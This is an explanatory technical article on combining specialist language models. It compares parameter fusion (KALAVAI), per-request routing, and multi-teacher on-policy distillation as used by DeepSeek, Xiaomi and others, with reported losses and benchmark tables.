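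A single larger model could learn both skills. Kumaresan jointly trained a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, and its average loss was 2.143, clearly better than the fused model's 2.218. The fused model was nearly as large, at 1.2 billion parameters, so its extra parameters would probably have been more useful in a single network. But the larger model took about three and a half times as much compute to train, and all the data had to be in one place. Kumaresan's stronger argument for fusion is that organizations such as hospitals could each train a specialist model without sharing patient records.

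Some of the other figures conflict. For models with 6.9 billion parameters, the fused model's advantage over the best specialist is 6.5% in the main results but 2.4% in the paper's list of experiments, for the same starting point. Kumaresan corrected errors in the evaluation during the project, which reduced the result for Pythia-410M from 14.2% to 7.7%. The list's 2.4% may date from before the correction.

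The lower losses brought little or no gain in benchmark scores. Across five tests, the fused model averaged 49.6% with 1-billion-parameter specialists, compared with 50.6% for the base model and 49.3% for joint training. With 6.9-billion-parameter specialists, it averaged 52.2%, compared with 51.6% for the base model. Each test had 500 questions, and Kumaresan treats differences of one or two points as noise.

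Running three specialists also takes about three times the memory and computation of running one. The fused model took 2.9 times as long to run as the base model when the specialists had 410 million parameters, and 3.4 times as long when they had 1 billion. So KALAVAI avoids interference, but every use of the model takes more memory, computation and time.

### Choosing one model for each request

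Running only the right specialist would take less computation than running all three. When Kumaresan sent each domain's text to its specialist, the average loss was 2.218, the same as with all three running. But Kumaresan already knew which domain each text came from, and a router for real requests would have to infer the domain.

Trained routers can be very good at choosing the right specialist. In the main experiment, the router gave the correct specialist more than 99% of the weight. But in one of three runs with specialists in Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code, the router sent Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist, and perplexity on Yoruba stayed at 41.5 instead of falling to 7.7 as in the other two.

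A router can also classify the subject correctly and still select a bad model. One of the twenty specialists in a larger experiment was trained on only 184 pieces of dialogue, and its loss on dialogue was 23.8% higher than the base model's. Kumaresan reasonably attributes this to the lack of data. Even so, the router gave that specialist 97% of the weight on dialogue.

Mixed requests are harder for a system that picks one whole model per request. One of Kumaresan's prompts asks for Python code that simulates the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, and such a system has to give the entire job to either the coding specialist or the fiction specialist. The fused model can switch specialists from one token to the next, and it switched 11 times over five such prompts.

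Using separate specialist models prevents interference and forgetting between them, because they share no parameters after they separate. It can also serve skills that require opposite behaviour, as with the separate Instruct and Thinking models from Alibaba's Qwen team. The drawbacks are extra storage, extra upkeep and the loss of positive transfer. Four specialists with 8 billion parameters each need as much memory as one general model with 32 billion. Running one specialist takes about a quarter of the computation per token, but a request that draws on several skills is then handled by only 8 billion parameters.

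### Distilling specialists into one student

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. If several specialist models serve as teachers, the developer has only one model to store and run afterward, and most of the extra computation happens during training.

DeepSeek used a simple form of this for DeepSeek-V3.2. It trained specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, as well as writing and general questions. Each specialist started from the same base model and went through extensive reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained the final model on examples the specialists generated. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, models trained this way performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences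 in that last stage to avoid the forgetting that separate stages can cause.

Many developers have since adopted on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own responses. The student answers a prompt, and the specialist for that domain calculates how probable it would have made each token. The training signal for a token y is

ln(π_T(y) / π_S(y))

where π_T(y) is the teacher's probability and π_S(y) is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is about −1.4, and training makes it less likely. Averaged over the student's responses, this reduces the KL divergence between student and teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues' findings suggest that learning from its own responses should also help the student keep its old skills.

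Xiaomi introduced its version with MiMo-V2-Flash to deal with what it calls the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. It trained specialist models in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, then distilled them into one student. Where no specialist was better than the student, an unchanged copy of the student served as the teacher. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives results for twelve tests, including these seven.

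| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Using tools (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Hard prompts (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
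| Searching the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve tests. A student can beat its teacher partly because Xiaomi normally adds a reward for correct results to the imitation signal. On web search, however, the student closed less than a third of the gap between its original score and the teacher's. Its creative writing got worse, even though the best teacher for writing was the student itself before distillation. The method was supposed to prevent this kind of see-saw, so Xiaomi's claim that it preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains" is wrong.

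Other developers have used more teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model distilled from seven specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one distilled from twelve, each "neither balanced nor deployable alone". DeepSeek used more than ten for DeepSeek-V4, completely replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek says this practically avoids the losses that often come with merging parameters or mixing domains in reinforcement learning.

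Experiments that vary the training method or mixture suggest that a trade-off remains between learning new skills and keeping old ones. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters on a group of agent tasks, using specialist teachers with either 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters. With the larger teachers, fine-tuning on their answers recovered 99.3% of their performance on those tasks, but the student lost 14.8 points on other tasks. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3% and lost 3.3 points. With teachers the same size as the student, every method recovered at least 96%, while fine-tuning lost 5.4 points on other tasks and on-policy distillation lost 2.1. When the teachers are much larger than the student, a developer may have to accept more forgetting for the student to learn more from them.

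Teachers can also interfere with each other. According to *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a teacher affects the student's performance in other domains even when it only receives prompts from its own. As one teacher's share of the prompts grows, the student's score on every test moves towards that teacher's score. If the mathematics teacher is poor at following instructions, giving it more prompts can make the student worse at following instructions too.

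The data-mixture problem recurs at this later stage of training, because equal numbers of prompts don't guarantee equal influence. If mathematics answers average 10,000 tokens and chat answers average 500, mathematics supplies about 95% of the tokens when each has the same number of prompts. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) points out that the student also learns different domains at different speeds. It describes how *Open-MOPD* (2026) tries to correct for both by balancing the tokens and giving more weight to domains where the student differs most from its teacher.

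Skills that no specialist covers need separate protection. According to *Branch and Consolidate*, the chip company Nvidia used an earlier copy of the student as the teacher for those skills in its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi did something similar with MiMo-V2.5. This method resembles the penalty that kept Colasurdo and colleagues' model from losing its English. It can protect only what the earlier copy could already do, and MiMo-V2-Flash's creative writing declined even with such a teacher.

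The finished student takes no more computing power to run than any other model of its size, but to produce it, the developer has to train every specialist first and keep them all available. Because each prompt usually goes to one teacher, adding teachers needn't increase the computation per batch, as the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* notes, but it does require more storage. DeepSeek's teachers can each have trillions of parameters, so it keeps them in central storage and loads them when needed. DeepSeek also compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, because using only the token the student chose gave noisier updates and often made training unstable. Motif 3's developers used the single-token version, which is less demanding.

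DeepSeek and Xiaomi have since moved in nearly opposite directions. DeepSeek replaced mixed reinforcement learning with distillation between V3.2 and V4. Xiaomi made distillation central to MiMo-V2-Flash, then put most of its effort for MiMo-V2.6 into one large mixed run, though it kept a distillation step to broaden the model's capabilities. Both approaches can evidently produce strong general models. To find out which better preserves existing skills, someone would have to train the same base model both ways with the same total compute, counting the compute used to train the specialists, and include tests of skills that neither method targeted.
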